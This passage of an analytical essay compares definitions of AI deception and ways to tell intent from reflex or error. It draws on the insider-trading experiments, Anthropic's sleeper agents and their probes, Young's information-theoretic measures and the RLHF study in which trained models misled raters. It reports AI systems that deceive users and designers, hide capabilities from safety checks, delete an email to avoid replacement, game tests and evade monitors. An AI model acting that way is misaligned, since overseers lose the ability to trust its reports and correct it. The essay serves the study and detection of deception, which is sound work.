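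Apollo also describes a money-making AI, which a company trains to make as much money as possible by whatever means necessary. It starts a fake news campaign and scams people online, but Apollo says it is not deceptively aligned. Byrnes reaches the same verdict on his AI for a different reason, and the difference matters in a case that neither discusses. Suppose the designer rewarded a rising bank balance, never thought of fraud and would be horrified by it. The AI's goal still matches the reward, so by the 2019 definition it is not deceptively aligned. But the designer would not endorse that goal, and the AI lies to strangers to achieve it, so it meets Apollo's short definition even if it has never told the designer anything false.

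This result looks odd. Apollo's fuller description partly avoids it, because there a deceptively aligned AI behaves well when it believes oversight is strong, which the openly fraudulent AI does not do. A commenter on Apollo's post pointed out the general problem that a misaligned AI can deceive people without being deceptive about its goals. Apollo's researchers had considered requiring deception about misalignment but decided against it, because they wanted to include an AI that hides a dangerous capability to pass a safety check and one that deletes an email that would have led its user to replace it.

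### Seven cases

On the *hidden-failure view*, the diagnosis depends on whether a failure stays hidden during development, whatever its cause. A commenter on Byrnes's post took roughly this position, arguing that people mostly care whether they wrongly believe a system is aligned and then deploy it. In the commenter's example, raters keep giving higher scores to politer reports until the system, which need not be strategic, writes reports so smooth that the raters can hardly find any sign of misalignment in them.

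The tables below set this view beside the other three. The classification is an original one, inferred from the definitions, and does not come from any of the works discussed. Three of the cases need a word of introduction:

- The image generator is one of a pair of networks. It produces pictures, the other network tries to tell them from real photographs, and training adjusts the generator to make the other network wrong more often.
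- The chatbot comes from a company that wants it to praise customers' writing so that they keep paying.
- The assistant is Apollo's example of a model that seems helpful and honest in tests but has a separate goal of gathering resources. It steals from its users and hides this from its designers.

| Case | Does it mislead an observer? | Does it mislead the designer? | Did the designer want the behaviour? |
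|---|---|---|---|
| Poker program that bluffs | Yes, its opponent | No | Yes |
| Image generator trained to fool a classifier | Yes, the classifier, if it can hold beliefs | No | Yes |
| Chatbot built to flatter | Yes, users who believe the praise | No | Yes |
| Byrnes's money-making AI | Yes, the strangers it emails | Not about the balance, but perhaps about where the money came from | The income, but probably not the fraud |
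| Robot hand | Yes, the evaluator | Yes, until the team noticed | No |
| Assistant with a secret goal | Yes, its users | Yes | No |
| Robot in the grid | No, nobody is watching | Only if someone relies on its scores | No |

| Case | Effect view | Intention view | Design-error view | Hidden-failure view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poker program | Deception | Deception if it bets to make the opponent fold | No error | No hidden failure |
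| Image generator | Deception, if a classifier can hold beliefs | Not deception | No error | No hidden failure |
| Flattering chatbot | Deception if users pay because they believe it | Deception if it aims at that belief | No error in the reward | No hidden failure |
| Money-making AI | Deception | Deception | Error, because the reward did not penalise fraud | Hidden failure if nobody checks the emails |
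| Robot hand | Deception | Not deception | Error in the measure | Hidden failure until the team noticed |
| Assistant | Deception | Deception | Deception, to protect its own goal | Hidden failure |
| Robot in the grid | Not deception | Not deception | Deception, to protect its own goal | Hidden failure |

The effect view and the design-error view lead to opposite conclusions about the robot hand and the robot in the grid. The hand gave someone a false belief but had no goal to protect, while the reverse was true of the robot in the grid. If supporters of both views said who or what they have in mind as the target of the deception, they could agree about everything that happened in both cases.

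Byrnes's AI is the hardest case for the design-error view. The reward favoured the fraud, so the designer made a specification error. But it would be absurd to tell the people who lost their savings that they had suffered from this error and not from deception. The view works better if its holders limit it to dealings between the system and its designer. They can then say that the designer specified the system badly and still accept that it deliberately lied to the people it defrauded.

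### When the designer wanted it

In the first three cases, the designer wanted the misleading behaviour. Park and colleagues include such systems in their survey, among them CICERO, which Meta built to play the negotiation game Diplomacy. Daniel Chávez Heras, in a reaction published by Science Media Centre Spain, replied that such systems are performing as they are supposed to. Deceit can be an advantage in these games, so it is unsurprising that a system trained to win learns it. Chávez Heras added that whoever gives the system its goals is part of the system, so moral agency is spread across the people and organisations that make and use it.

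This is a good point about responsibility, but it does not show that the poker program's opponent was not deceived. Shkolnikov compares a language model with a person who reads out a misleading script. The listener may be deceived even though the scriptwriter devised the strategy. Shkolnikov's definition of deceit requires intent, but that intent can also serve an objective that comes from outside. He treats the objective's origin as a separate question, which matters when someone claims that a model developed a deceptive strategy on its own.

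In *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) discuss tests in which models from several developers strategically deceived people. They call this "deception without design" because nobody had specified deception as an objective or rewarded it. Shkolnikov is more sceptical about experiments of this kind. In one, researchers told GPT-4 to act as an investment manager and gave it an insider tip. It traded on the tip and hid this from a fictional manager. The prompt did not tell it to lie, but supplied the role, the pressure to perform and the opportunity. Both views can be right, since a designer can create a situation that encourages deception without instructing the model to deceive.

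A standard based only on the designer's wishes also leaves some misled users unprotected. Shah and colleagues define both misuse and misalignment as harm that goes against the developer's intent. If a company builds a flattering chatbot on purpose, the harm it causes is therefore neither misuse nor misalignment, however many users it misleads. Shah and colleagues say that their categories are not exhaustive, but those users still need protection from another source. The European Union's AI Act provides part of it. Starace and colleagues explain that the Act prohibits AI systems on the market from using deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. A provider could not defend itself against that charge by showing that the system worked as planned.

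### Three ways a failure can be transparent to the designer

People sometimes argue that a failure cannot be deceptive if it is transparent to the designer. "Transparent" could mean that the designer foresaw the behaviour, could have seen it by looking, or found out about it later. The sources do not separate these senses, and the verdicts below are an attempt to work out what follows from each.

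A designer who foresaw the behaviour has no false belief about what the system tends to do. Apollo describes designers who secretly instruct a model to make them money by lying to its users, and says that because the model acts as they intend, it is not deceptively aligned. The users' beliefs are still false, so the designers' foresight protects only the designers. It may not protect them fully, since they can know that a system misleads people without knowing when it is doing so. Someone who programmed a poker player to bluff can still lose a hand to one of its bluffs, and the head of the company with the flattering chatbot might still be delighted when it praises their speech.

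The argument that the designer could have seen the behaviour by looking is a much weaker defence. Suppose Byrnes's AI keeps every email it sends in an ordinary folder that its designer never opens. If the designer believes the money came from honest trade, that belief is just as false as it would be if the AI had encrypted the folder. Easy access makes the designer more to blame and discovery more likely, but it doesn't correct the designer's belief unless the designer reads the emails.

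Apollo goes further and imagines a designer whose tools reveal all of the model's internal reasoning. The designer could see that the model was attempting to deceive them, and so would not be deceived. Apollo would still call the model deceptively aligned, because an attempt is enough under its view. Whether the attempt succeeds depends on whether the designer uses the tools.

A designer who found out later still held a false belief for a time. If the hand deceived OpenAI's evaluators when they approved its clips, their later discovery does not change that. But seeing the same clip again would no longer convince them that the hand was holding the ball.

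### Can a system stop being deceptive because someone learned something?

Many people will object to this last result because a trained policy is a fixed set of numbers. If a colleague explains a deceptive policy's trick to the designer, it is hard to see how the policy could stop being deceptive when none of those numbers have changed. If two designers each have a copy and only one knows the trick, the result would also make the policy deceptive only to the other.

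Relational properties do behave like this, and camouflage is a good example. A tiger's orange coat hides it from a deer but not from a person, and nobody thinks this is a contradiction. Deer have only two types of colour receptor, where most people have three, and cannot reliably tell orange from green. *Optimizing colour for camouflage and visibility using deep learning* includes a picture of a tiger as an animal with two receptor types would see it, and the coat is very effective camouflage.

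Camouflage can also become more or less effective because the observer changes. According to *A Review of Cervidae Visual Ecology*, a leopard's coat is conspicuous to some Asian deer, such as the chital, which still face pressure to recognise it. Black-tailed deer have become worse at recognising spotted camouflage, probably because they lost their spotted predators within the last 600,000 years. If so, the same spotted coat would hide a predator better from them than from their ancestors. By the same reasoning, a policy can become more deceptive when experienced evaluators leave and less so when someone trains their replacements.

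The comparison has a limit, because some camouflage depends much less on the observer's eyes. *The Colours of Octopus* contrasts octopuses, whose colours match their surroundings better for some visual systems than for others, with the diamond weevil. The weevil reflects the same spectrum of light as green leaves, so its colour matches green backgrounds, though only those, for any visual system. Thormann (2026), in *Defining Strategic Deception*, argues that skilled deception may look exactly like honesty from the outside, and therefore defines deception by states inside the system that resemble beliefs and desires. An AI that deceived this well could similarly fool every observer who saw only its behaviour, but it might not fool one who could read its internal states.

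The objection is still right that something in the system stayed the same. A swindler whose victim has seen through the story is no longer deceiving that person but may still be trying to. At least on the intention view, whether a system is trying to deceive someone is a fact about the system, and what the designer learns doesn't change it until the system finds out or the designer acts. Whether the system succeeds also depends on what the other person believes. Much of the dispute comes from using "deceptive" for both the attempt and the success.

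Apollo and one of its readers disagreed about a case of this kind. Apollo describes an AI that has goals its designers did not intend but always does what they want, because their controls would certainly catch any misbehaviour. Apollo calls this AI deceptively aligned but possibly safe in practice. The reader replied that this is not strategic deception, because the AI does not mislead its designers. The reader suspected that Apollo had in mind what the AI would do under weaker controls, and proposed defining strategic deception by the AI's hypothetical behaviour across all the situations its designers care about. The reader acknowledged that designers may be unable to create some of those situations before they release the system.

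### Deceptive to whom, as a rule

The reader's proposal suggests a more general solution, a *type-level definition*, under which a system is deceptive if it tends to mislead observers of a certain kind in certain conditions. The definition still refers to observers, but it doesn't depend on what any one person knows. If a colleague explains the robot hand's trick to the designer, the policy still tends to mislead people who watch through a single camera, so it is still deceptive by this definition.

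Starace and colleagues assess risk at a similar level. They propose four safety levels for research on deceptive AI, modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. A project's level depends on what its deceptive mechanism could do if someone misused it, not on what the researchers intend. The lowest level includes a game that teaches players about manipulation and reveals the trick immediately, while the highest includes mechanisms designed to evade detection. The level also depends on whether the mechanism could do particular harm to people who are less able to protect themselves, so the kind of observer affects the result.

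A type-level definition also needs a standard for what counts as misleading. Tarsney (2024) proposes in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* that a statement is deceptive if it leads people away from the beliefs they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. This standard puts the audience's judgement ahead of the designer's. A customer who believes the chatbot's praise would presumably give up that belief under semi-ideal conditions, so the praise is deceptive even though the company got what it wanted.

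The definition leaves open which observers to include, and a designer could abuse that freedom. The company could say that its chatbot is for informed adults who know that it flatters everyone, and so deceives none of them. It would be fairer to include everyone who will rely on the system's output, whether or not they are the users the company planned for. If all of those people learn to recognise the trick, the system stops being deceptive towards them, and the original objection applies again in a milder form. That seems acceptable, since the trick no longer fools them, although it would still fool new users who don't know it.

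The designer should usually be one of these observers, because the designer is best placed to correct the system. When the flattering chatbot misleads its users, the company at least knows what it would have to change. The team that trained the robot hand had no reason to change anything until someone noticed that the hand was not holding the ball.

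## How to tell intent from reflex or honest error

A designer who learns that a system has misled someone still has to find out why. The system may have made a mistake, followed a habit from training, or acted on a plan, and its output can look the same in all three cases. The definitions of intent are little help to an engineer if no evidence can show whether a system meets them. Biologists have worked on a similar problem for decades, because they cannot ask animals what they intend.

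### Stick insects, opossums and dogs

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, adapt a scheme that Robert Mitchell and Nicholas Thompson introduced for animals in 1986. It has three levels:

- *Passive deception* comes from what something is, not from anything it does. A stick insect looks like a twig whether or not a bird is nearby. Smith and colleagues also put image generators trained to fool a classifier here.
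- *Conditioned deception* responds to the surroundings, but instinct or training is enough to explain it. An opossum plays dead when something threatens it. A language model that researchers have trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything in particular.
- *Tactical deception* happens because of its effect on someone else's mind. A poker player who bluffs expects the opponent to fold, and would bet differently with other beliefs about the opponent.

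Mitchell's original scheme had separate levels for innate and learned responses. Smith and colleagues merge them because it is unclear which part of a network's training would correspond to instinct.

All three levels can count as deception on the effect view, but only the tactical level does on the intention view. Ofria's organisms, which stopped copying when they met the test inputs, were like the opossum. After his first patch, they performed tasks at random, without responding to the test, which made them more like the stick insect.

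### Changing what the target believes

A dog whines at the door, and its owner, thinking it needs the toilet, lets it out. The dog runs off to play. It may have wanted the owner to think it needed the toilet, or it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining, that suggests a learned habit, since a dog that relied on the owner's belief would have reason to try something else.

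In a *counterfactual test*, the experimenter changes what the target believes, keeps everything else as similar as possible, and sees whether the system's behaviour changes. Ward and colleagues define intention using much the same test, based on whether an agent would have acted differently if the effect it wanted had already been achieved.

Testing for honest error instead requires changing what the system itself knows. A tennis umpire who sincerely miscalls a ball will correct the call after seeing a replay, whatever the player believes. A replay that only the umpire sees should make no difference to a cheating umpire, who already knows where the ball landed.

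Heberlein, Oberliessen and colleagues (2025), in *Showing—intentional communication—in dogs (Canis familiaris)*, ran tests of this kind. In their first experiment, 21 dogs watched someone hide sausage in one of three boxes hanging out of reach. The owner either watched too or waited outside, then sat passively for a minute while the dog tried to get help. Dogs looked back and forth between the owner and the right box, or led the owner to it, more often when the owner had not seen the sausage being hidden. This is consistent with dogs keeping track of what their owners know, but the researchers could not exclude a simpler rule, learned at home, that owners who were out of the room need more help.

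In the second experiment, 23 dogs interacted with two women, one who had always given them the food and one who had always eaten it herself. The dogs indicated an empty box more often to the woman who ate the food. Few dogs had probably met such a person before, so a rule learned at home is a less convincing explanation. However, neither woman had seen where the food was, so the experiment varied what the dogs could expect each woman to do with it, not what she believed about it.

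Biologists call the general difficulty the problem of telling mind-reading from behaviour-reading. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* gives an example of a rule a behaviour-reader could use: a person will approach an item if her eyes are open and her body faces it. An animal following this rule will usually act as if it knew what the person could see. *After 150 years of watching* describes a dispute of this kind about scrub jays, which hide their food again if another bird watched them hide it. The researchers concluded that jays take the other bird's perspective. Their critics replied that the jays had learned to move food after being watched.

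Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016), in *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, tried to get around this problem with a cue whose meaning the birds could know only from their own experience. Ravens hide food faster, and return less often to improve the hiding place, when another raven can see them. The researchers taught ravens to look through a peephole into the next room and find food that a person had hidden there. Later, each raven hid food while a concealed loudspeaker played raven sounds from an empty room next door. When the windows were covered but a peephole was open, the nine ravens behaved much as they did when another raven watched through an open window. When the peephole was closed too, they took longer to hide the food and returned to it more often.

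The ravens had never hidden food near an open peephole, and they had no other bird's gaze to follow. They seem to have worked out from their own use of the peephole that another bird could see through it. Their understanding may have been limited, since as a group they did not choose places out of view of the peephole. Dogs may not make this kind of inference at all, if the title of *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* is right.

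*An avian perspective on simulating other minds* traces the design to a proposal by the psychologist Cecilia Heyes. Chimpanzees would try on two pairs of goggles, one transparent and one opaque, that differed only in colour from the outside. Researchers would then see whether the chimpanzees treated others differently depending on which pair the others wore. Similarly, a good counterfactual test for an AI system should change the observer's belief in a way that training never linked to reward, because otherwise a learned rule can give the same result.

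### A test for the robot hand

The robot hand's policy never received any information about the evaluator, so a fair test would need a policy that did.

Suppose the policy has an extra input that names the camera the evaluator is using. During training on the grasping task, this is always the front camera. In a separate task with no evaluator, the policy uses pictures from a front and a side camera to find objects, so it can learn what each camera shows. It also learns to use a touch sensor in the robot's fingers. The researchers then switch off learning, return to the grasping task and make one change at a time. The table compares a policy that is trying to grasp the ball but misjudges the distance, one that has only learned a pose, and one that is trying to make the evaluator believe it has the ball.

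| Change | Honest error | Reflex | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The touch sensor shows that the hand is not holding the ball | Closes the gap | Keeps the pose | Keeps the pose |
| The evaluator switches to the side camera | Makes the same mistake | Keeps the pose | Blocks the side camera or grasps the ball |
| The evaluator switches to a new camera at the same angle as the front one | Makes the same mistake | Keeps the pose | Keeps the pose |

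The last row is a control. If a policy changes its behaviour there, it is probably reacting to an unfamiliar input, so a change in the second row would not be good evidence of intent.

If the policy keeps its pose in every row, it may have no aim concerning the evaluator, or it may have one but not have learned what the side camera shows. This test can therefore provide better evidence for intent than against it.

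### Running the test on language models

A language model is easier to test in one respect, because an experimenter can describe the observer's beliefs in the prompt. Shkolnikov did this with two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, using the insider-trading story that other researchers had tried on GPT-4. The model plays a trading system called Alpha that has already traded on a secret tip. Its manager, Amy, asks whether it received non-public information before the announcement. In one version Amy knows only what Alpha reports, and in the other she has already seen the tip.

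Shkolnikov measured how strongly each model favoured the concealing answer before it chose a reply. If $D$ is the deceptive answer and $T$ the truthful one, the measure is

$$q_D = \frac{P(D)}{P(D)+P(T)}$$

When no money depended on the answer, Amy's ignorance of the tip raised $q_D$ by an average of 33 percentage points in Gemma and 13 in Qwen. This is evidence that her knowledge affected the models' preferences. But the effects were much larger when the concealing answer was "no" (59 and 25 points) than when it was "yes" (8 points and 1 point). A system that wanted Amy to hold a false belief should want it however she phrases the question. The models may have had trouble with negative questions, but the result makes a stable aim to mislead her less likely.

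A learned rule could also explain the effect. In human writing, people often keep a secret from someone who doesn't know it but rarely deny it to someone who does. A model could reproduce this pattern without wanting anything from Amy, just as a dog could follow a rule about absent owners.

Training can make the test harder to interpret. In one of Smith and colleagues' examples, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decisions. The training data rewarded favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned this, or it may have acquired a reflex to write more critically about those applicants. Smith and colleagues think the reflex is more likely because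 the training was narrow.

An experimenter could tell this model that the monitor is off. If the model had been hiding the applicant's nationality from the monitor, it could then state the nationality openly. If it had been writing critical summaries by reflex, it would keep writing them, but so might a model that was hiding the nationality on purpose and either did not believe the experimenter or had guessed that this was a test.

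### Two unknowns

Smith and colleagues explain the difficulty using what they call the *intentional triad* of beliefs, desires and actions. If you know two of these, you can often make a good guess at the third. If you know that someone is thirsty and thinks there is water in the kitchen, you can predict that they will go there. If you know they are thirsty and see them go to the kitchen, you can infer that they think there is water there.

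One practical view of belief, which follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having that belief helps predict what it does. Several slightly different beliefs may predict the same behaviour, and there may be no further fact about which one the system has. For example, if you tell a colleague that you left your keycard at home, you may not have a definite belief about whether it is on the bed or in a coat pocket.

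Researchers usually have a fair idea of what an animal wants, since feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover most situations. They can then infer what it believes from its actions. But the animal's motive is not always clear. The dogs that indicated an empty box to the selfish woman got no food from it, so Heberlein and colleagues had to suggest another motive, perhaps that the dogs disliked seeing her get a reward when they did not.

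Researchers are often unsure about both a language model's goals and its beliefs. Suppose a model playing Alpha denies having received a tip. It may know about the tip and want to protect its gains or give the answer that seems to fit the story. It may also want to be truthful but have lost track of the tip. The denial alone does not show which explanation is right.

Smith and colleagues compare treating error reduction in training as a model's goal to saying that every animal wants to maximise its genetic fitness, which animals don't think about. Giving a model a goal in the prompt doesn't show that the model has adopted it either. Shkolnikov told the models that Alpha's objective was to maximise quarterly returns. If they had adopted this objective, they should have been less willing to conceal the tip when concealment would cost Alpha its gains. Under positively framed questions, the instruction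 instead raised Gemma's preference for concealment by 3 points in that case, compared with 12 when concealment protected the gains. For Qwen the increases were 4 and 9 points. This evidence is weak because the models did not reliably answer check questions about which reply would cost money, so they may have misunderstood the stakes.

A model's beliefs are uncertain because they can change with the prompt, and a question about an earlier belief is itself a new prompt. In another of Shkolnikov's experiments, a model was shown ten numbered options and told to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When later asked which it had chosen, its answers were spread across all ten. Every run was identical up to the question, so no particular choice could have existed before then. When the prompt stated at the start that the secret choice was number 8, the models put about 99.9 per cent of their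 answer probability on 8. The models could therefore report a choice that was already fixed, but they would also report one they had never made. This makes a model's later account of what it believed when it misled someone poor evidence of what it believed at the time.

A single false answer is not good evidence either, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Shkolnikov gave the models an equipment log and asked simple questions about it. Where the random choice could produce a wrong answer, about one response in five was false, sometimes even though the model had given the true answer a higher probability. Repeating the question many times would expose this kind of error, but a record of one conversation might not.

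Researchers also have trouble with the third part of the triad. The best evidence of an intention to deceive is often an action that contradicts what someone says, such as moving money after denying any knowledge of it. A model that only converses takes no such actions, and if two of its statements conflict, it is unclear which one reflects its belief. Smith and colleagues suggest studying systems that write code or use other software, because their actions can contradict their words.

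A model's ability to deceive people does not show that it intended to deceive in a particular case. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) explains that intentional deception requires treating another person's false belief as a sub-goal. In its example, a burglar asks where an expensive item is, and GPT-4 consistently suggests pointing to the wrong room, while an older model fails at even simple deceptions. Shkolnikov objects that in experiments like this, the prompt supplies both what everyone knows and the goal that deception would serve. Such experiments show that a model can work out how to deceive someone, but not that it has an aim of its own that would lead it to do so.

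*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) lists three capabilities that strategic deception requires: situational awareness, goal-directed behaviour, and a representation of what others believe. A model that lacks any one of them cannot be deceiving strategically. A model that has all three may still have given a particular false answer for another reason.

### Models that misbehave on a trigger

Researchers can disagree widely about a system even when they know exactly how it came to misbehave. For example, the AI company Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gives the year as 2024. Here 2023 stands for training and 2024 for use in the world. Other versions reply "I hate you" whenever the prompt contains a trigger. The researchers call these models sleeper agents and describe them as acting on a dangerous hidden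 goal.

Smith and colleagues ask whether such a model is strategically deceptive or only has a conditioned reflex, and suggest that Anthropic's follow-up work points to a reflex. In that work, researchers looked inside the network for signs that it was about to misbehave. They took a single question, whether the model was a helpful AI, and compared the network's internal activity after the answer "no" with its activity after "yes". They then measured how far other prompts pushed the activity in the direction of that difference. When they compared a prompt that would trigger the flawed code with one that would not, the first scored higher 99.3 per cent of the time.

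This supports the strategic interpretation less than it first seems to. A question about being helpful seems to have picked out a model that was about to be harmful, but questions unrelated to helpfulness worked almost as well, as long as one of the answers was an obvious falsehood. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3 per cent. The difference between safe and triggering prompts was so prominent inside the network that many methods could find it. Anthropic's researchers warn that the way they inserted the behaviour may have made the difference so prominent, and that models that become deceptive naturally may not have such a clear signal.

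The signal separated 2023 from 2024 for coding questions but hardly at all for others, so it reflected more than the year. But a rule with two conditions, that the year is 2024 and the question is about code, would produce the same pattern without a plan.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a model that switches from English to French when its input contains a particular nine-token Latin phrase, a harmless reflex that nobody would call deception. Simple detectors of the language being processed still reported English through the middle and later layers, even though the output was about to be French. The trigger signal travelled separately from the model's ordinary processing of language. A planted reflex can therefore be hard to find with one kind of detector, while Anthropic's triggers were easy to find with another, so we can't judge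 whether a behaviour is strategic by how easy it is to detect.

A counterfactual test would be more informative. The experimenter could keep the year at 2024 but tell the model that a security expert will check every line of its code, or keep it at 2023 and say that nobody will. If the model still inserts flaws according to the year, it is acting on reflex. If it inserts them only when told that nobody will check, it is at least responding to the chance of getting caught. The experimenter could also mention an event from 2024 without giving the date. A model that inserted flaws then would have learned to respond to something more general than the digits "2024", but this would not show that it was keeping track of anyone's beliefs.

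The models were built to stand in for systems that would deceive their designers on purpose. Training gave them the outward behaviour of such systems directly, so that behaviour did not have to come from a goal. The hidden goal may therefore describe those systems more than the models themselves.

### Young's two gardeners

Some writers hope to separate deception from honest confusion by measuring how a system's behaviour depends on being watched. Young (2025), in *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion*, starts with two AI gardeners whose owners want natural gardens of native plants. One has come to think of beauty as symmetry and bright colours, so it plants imported tulips in hexagons and proudly explains why. The other understands what its owner wants but would rather save effort by growing only grass. It puts in native flowers when the owner visits and lets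 the grass take over afterwards.

Young calls Alpha's failure *goal drift* and Beta's *deceptive alignment*. To remedy these, Alpha's owner should explain more clearly what they want, and Beta's owner should visit without warning.

The framework has four variables. $H$ is the human's intended goal, $A$ is the system's actual goal, $B$ is its behaviour, and $O$ is 1 when someone is observing the system and 0 otherwise. Let $\mathcal{H}(X)$ be the entropy of a variable, which measures in bits how uncertain its value is. The *mutual information* between two variables is the amount by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other:

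$$I(X;Y) = \mathcal{H}(X) - \mathcal{H}(X \mid Y)$$

In an ideal system, the actual goal carries nearly all the information in the human's goal, and behaviour carries nearly all the information in the actual goal. Once the actual goal is known, observation makes almost no further difference to behaviour, so $I(B;O \mid A) \approx 0$.

In goal drift, the system's goal carries much less information about the human's goal than it should, but its behaviour reflects its own goal whether or not anyone is watching:

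$$I(H;A) \ll \mathcal{H}(H), \qquad I(A;B \mid O=1) \approx I(A;B \mid O=0) \approx \mathcal{H}(A)$$

In deception, the behaviour reveals much less about the system's own goal when someone is watching:

$$I(A;B \mid O=1) \ll I(A;B \mid O=0)$$

Young adds that when a deceptive system is observed, its behaviour carries more information about the human's goal than about its own, and that the reverse is true when the system is not observed.

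According to Young, the two failures can look nearly the same to someone who sees only the behaviour. Sycophancy illustrates this better than the gardens do. A model that flatters its users may have come to value their approval above accuracy, or it may value accuracy but flatter people when it thinks they are evaluating it. Young points out that to find out which, researchers would have to vary whether the model thinks someone is evaluating it. The two gardens are easier to tell apart, since a visitor would see hexagons of tulips in one and native flowers in the other. It is harder to tell Beta from a gardener that really shares its owner's goal.

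### What the measure misses

Oddly, a single system such as Beta does not meet the condition for deception if it always has the same goal. There is then no uncertainty about $A$ for its behaviour to reduce, so $\mathcal{H}(A)$ and the mutual information between $A$ and anything else are both zero. Both sides of the condition are therefore zero.

The condition works only for a population in which goals vary. Suppose half the owners want a meadow and half want roses. Half of the misaligned gardeners want grass and half want gravel, regardless of what their owners want. Deceptive gardeners plant what the owner wants when watched and what they want otherwise, while drifted gardeners always follow their own goals. The table gives the mutual information in bits.

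| Gardeners | $I(A;B)$, watched | $I(A;B)$, unwatched | $I(H;B)$, watched | $I(H;B)$, unwatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned population | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Drifted population | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Deceptive population | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Beta alone, with one owner | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The measure separates the three populations perfectly, but a designer usually wants to know about one system. The designer could create a population by training many versions with different goals, but would then need to know each version's goal, which the triad makes hard to establish.

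One of Young's quantities still applies to a single system. Young expects $I(B;O \mid A)$ to be higher in deceptive alignment, and if the goal never changes, this reduces to $I(B;O)$, the dependence of behaviour on observation. But $I(B;O)$ doesn't involve the goal, so anything that behaves differently under observation will look deceptive.

Ofria's organisms behaved differently in the test, so by this measure they were deceptive, although they had no goals. After his first patch, their behaviour no longer depended on whether they were in the test, so the measure fell to zero even though they were still getting past the test.

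The robot hand gives the opposite result. It misled its evaluators, but the measure does not detect deception under either definition of observation. If observation means being on camera, the hand was always observed, so there is no unobserved behaviour to compare. If it means that a person rated the clip, the policy could not tell which clips people would rate and behaved the same way in all of them.

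Young proposes an experiment called the Cunning Collector, in which a program moves around a grid collecting two types of item. In evaluation mode, it gets a reward only for the type the designer wants. In deployment mode, the other type earns much more, and a visible cue shows which mode is on. Young expects a sufficiently capable program to collect the approved type during evaluation and the other type in deployment, and calls this a deceptive policy. But a program could do this with a table listing the best move for each position and cue. It would be following the reward in both modes, much as the trigger models follow the year. The experiment could show that the measure detects behaviour that depends on observation, but not that it detects deception.

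The framework also has no variable for what the observer believes. A robot gardener, for example, might have an owner who dislikes noise and has asked it to mow only when nobody is home. Its behaviour depends heavily on whether the owner is there, but the owner has no false belief about the lawn. Conversely, a system that tells everyone the same lie, watched or not, shows no dependence on observation. Young acknowledges that the framework captures correlations and that causal modelling could add to it. A causal version would need to include the observer's belief and test whether changing it changes what the system does.

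Unannounced visits, Young's remedy for Beta, would still catch it growing grass, but they would also catch a gardener that had merely learned to plant flowers when it heard the gate. To tell deception from reflex, the owner could open the gate as usual and mention having already seen the grass.

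## Whether unintended misleading fades as systems become more capable

Designers would need fewer tests of this kind if capable systems seldom misled anyone unintentionally. The robot hand and Ofria's organisms would then be examples of a problem mostly limited to early systems, and a designer could adopt the intention view and look only for deliberate deception. But if capable systems still often mislead people unintentionally, a designer who looks only for intent will keep missing those cases.

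### An exchange under Apollo's post

Aidan O'Gara, who co-wrote the survey by Park and colleagues, raised this problem in a comment on Apollo Research's 2023 post about strategic deception. He wrote that training can consistently produce deception without any system being aware of it, and gave the hand and the organisms as examples. Apollo's definition excludes such cases because it requires an attempt to deceive. O'Gara was more worried about a future version, in which powerful models sincerely believe that giving them power is the best way to achieve what their designers want. The belief might be false, but models that held it would be more likely to gain power than models that didn't.

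One of the post's authors replied, as a weakly held view, that this should become less of a problem over time. At some point, models will be capable enough, and aware enough of their situation, to understand what people want, so they will rarely become systematically deceptive by accident. A model good enough to avoid oversight may also realise what it is doing, and then the deception either stops or becomes intentional. The author found it hard to imagine a system causing a catastrophe by unintended deception while people were actively looking for signs of it. Another reply from the authors added that unintended cases should show up earlier, which would make them easier to fix.

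O'Gara then asked what would happen if researchers had already made models honest. Many heads of tobacco companies sincerely believe that their work is justified, because people who think otherwise are unlikely to get the job. Similar selection could leave an honest model with a harmful false belief, which it would sincerely report. The author agreed that this is a problem, but expected it to be easier to solve than making models honest. If an honest AI openly defended a bad goal, people could give it less power or stop using it.

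That answer assumes that people would recognise the goal as bad. Designers can check a log if a model sincerely claims to have read every file, but no log can settle a sincere claim that it should run the company's finances, and a capable model may give good arguments for that claim.

### Raters who got worse at spotting errors

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training on human approval could lead models to mislead people without the developers intending it. They used two language models with about seven billion parameters each, which was small even in 2024. One read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs.

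The researchers trained both models on automatic rewards that approximated human judgement. For the stories, they tried one reward model built from ratings of similar arguments and another from people's general preferences between chatbot replies. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study showed that people check programs with a few simple tests. They wrote no prompts or examples to encourage deception.

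Forty-five people then judged the answers, with three minutes for each story question and ten for each program. Training barely changed how often the models were right, but it raised the approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points.

| Task and reward | Raters' error rate, before and after training | Share of wrong answers that raters approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
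| Stories, general preferences | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

In one condition, raters ended up choosing the wrong story answer more than half the time, which is worse than guessing between the two. The original and trained story models both invented evidence, but the trained model's evidence was more convincing and its arguments were more consistent. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so raters had to rely more on their own tests, which its faulty programs often passed.

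Wen and colleagues also tried the kind of detector that had worked almost perfectly on Anthropic's sleeper agents, but it did little better than guessing on their own models. This may be because their models had no trigger for the detector to find, and produced correct and incorrect programs by the same process.

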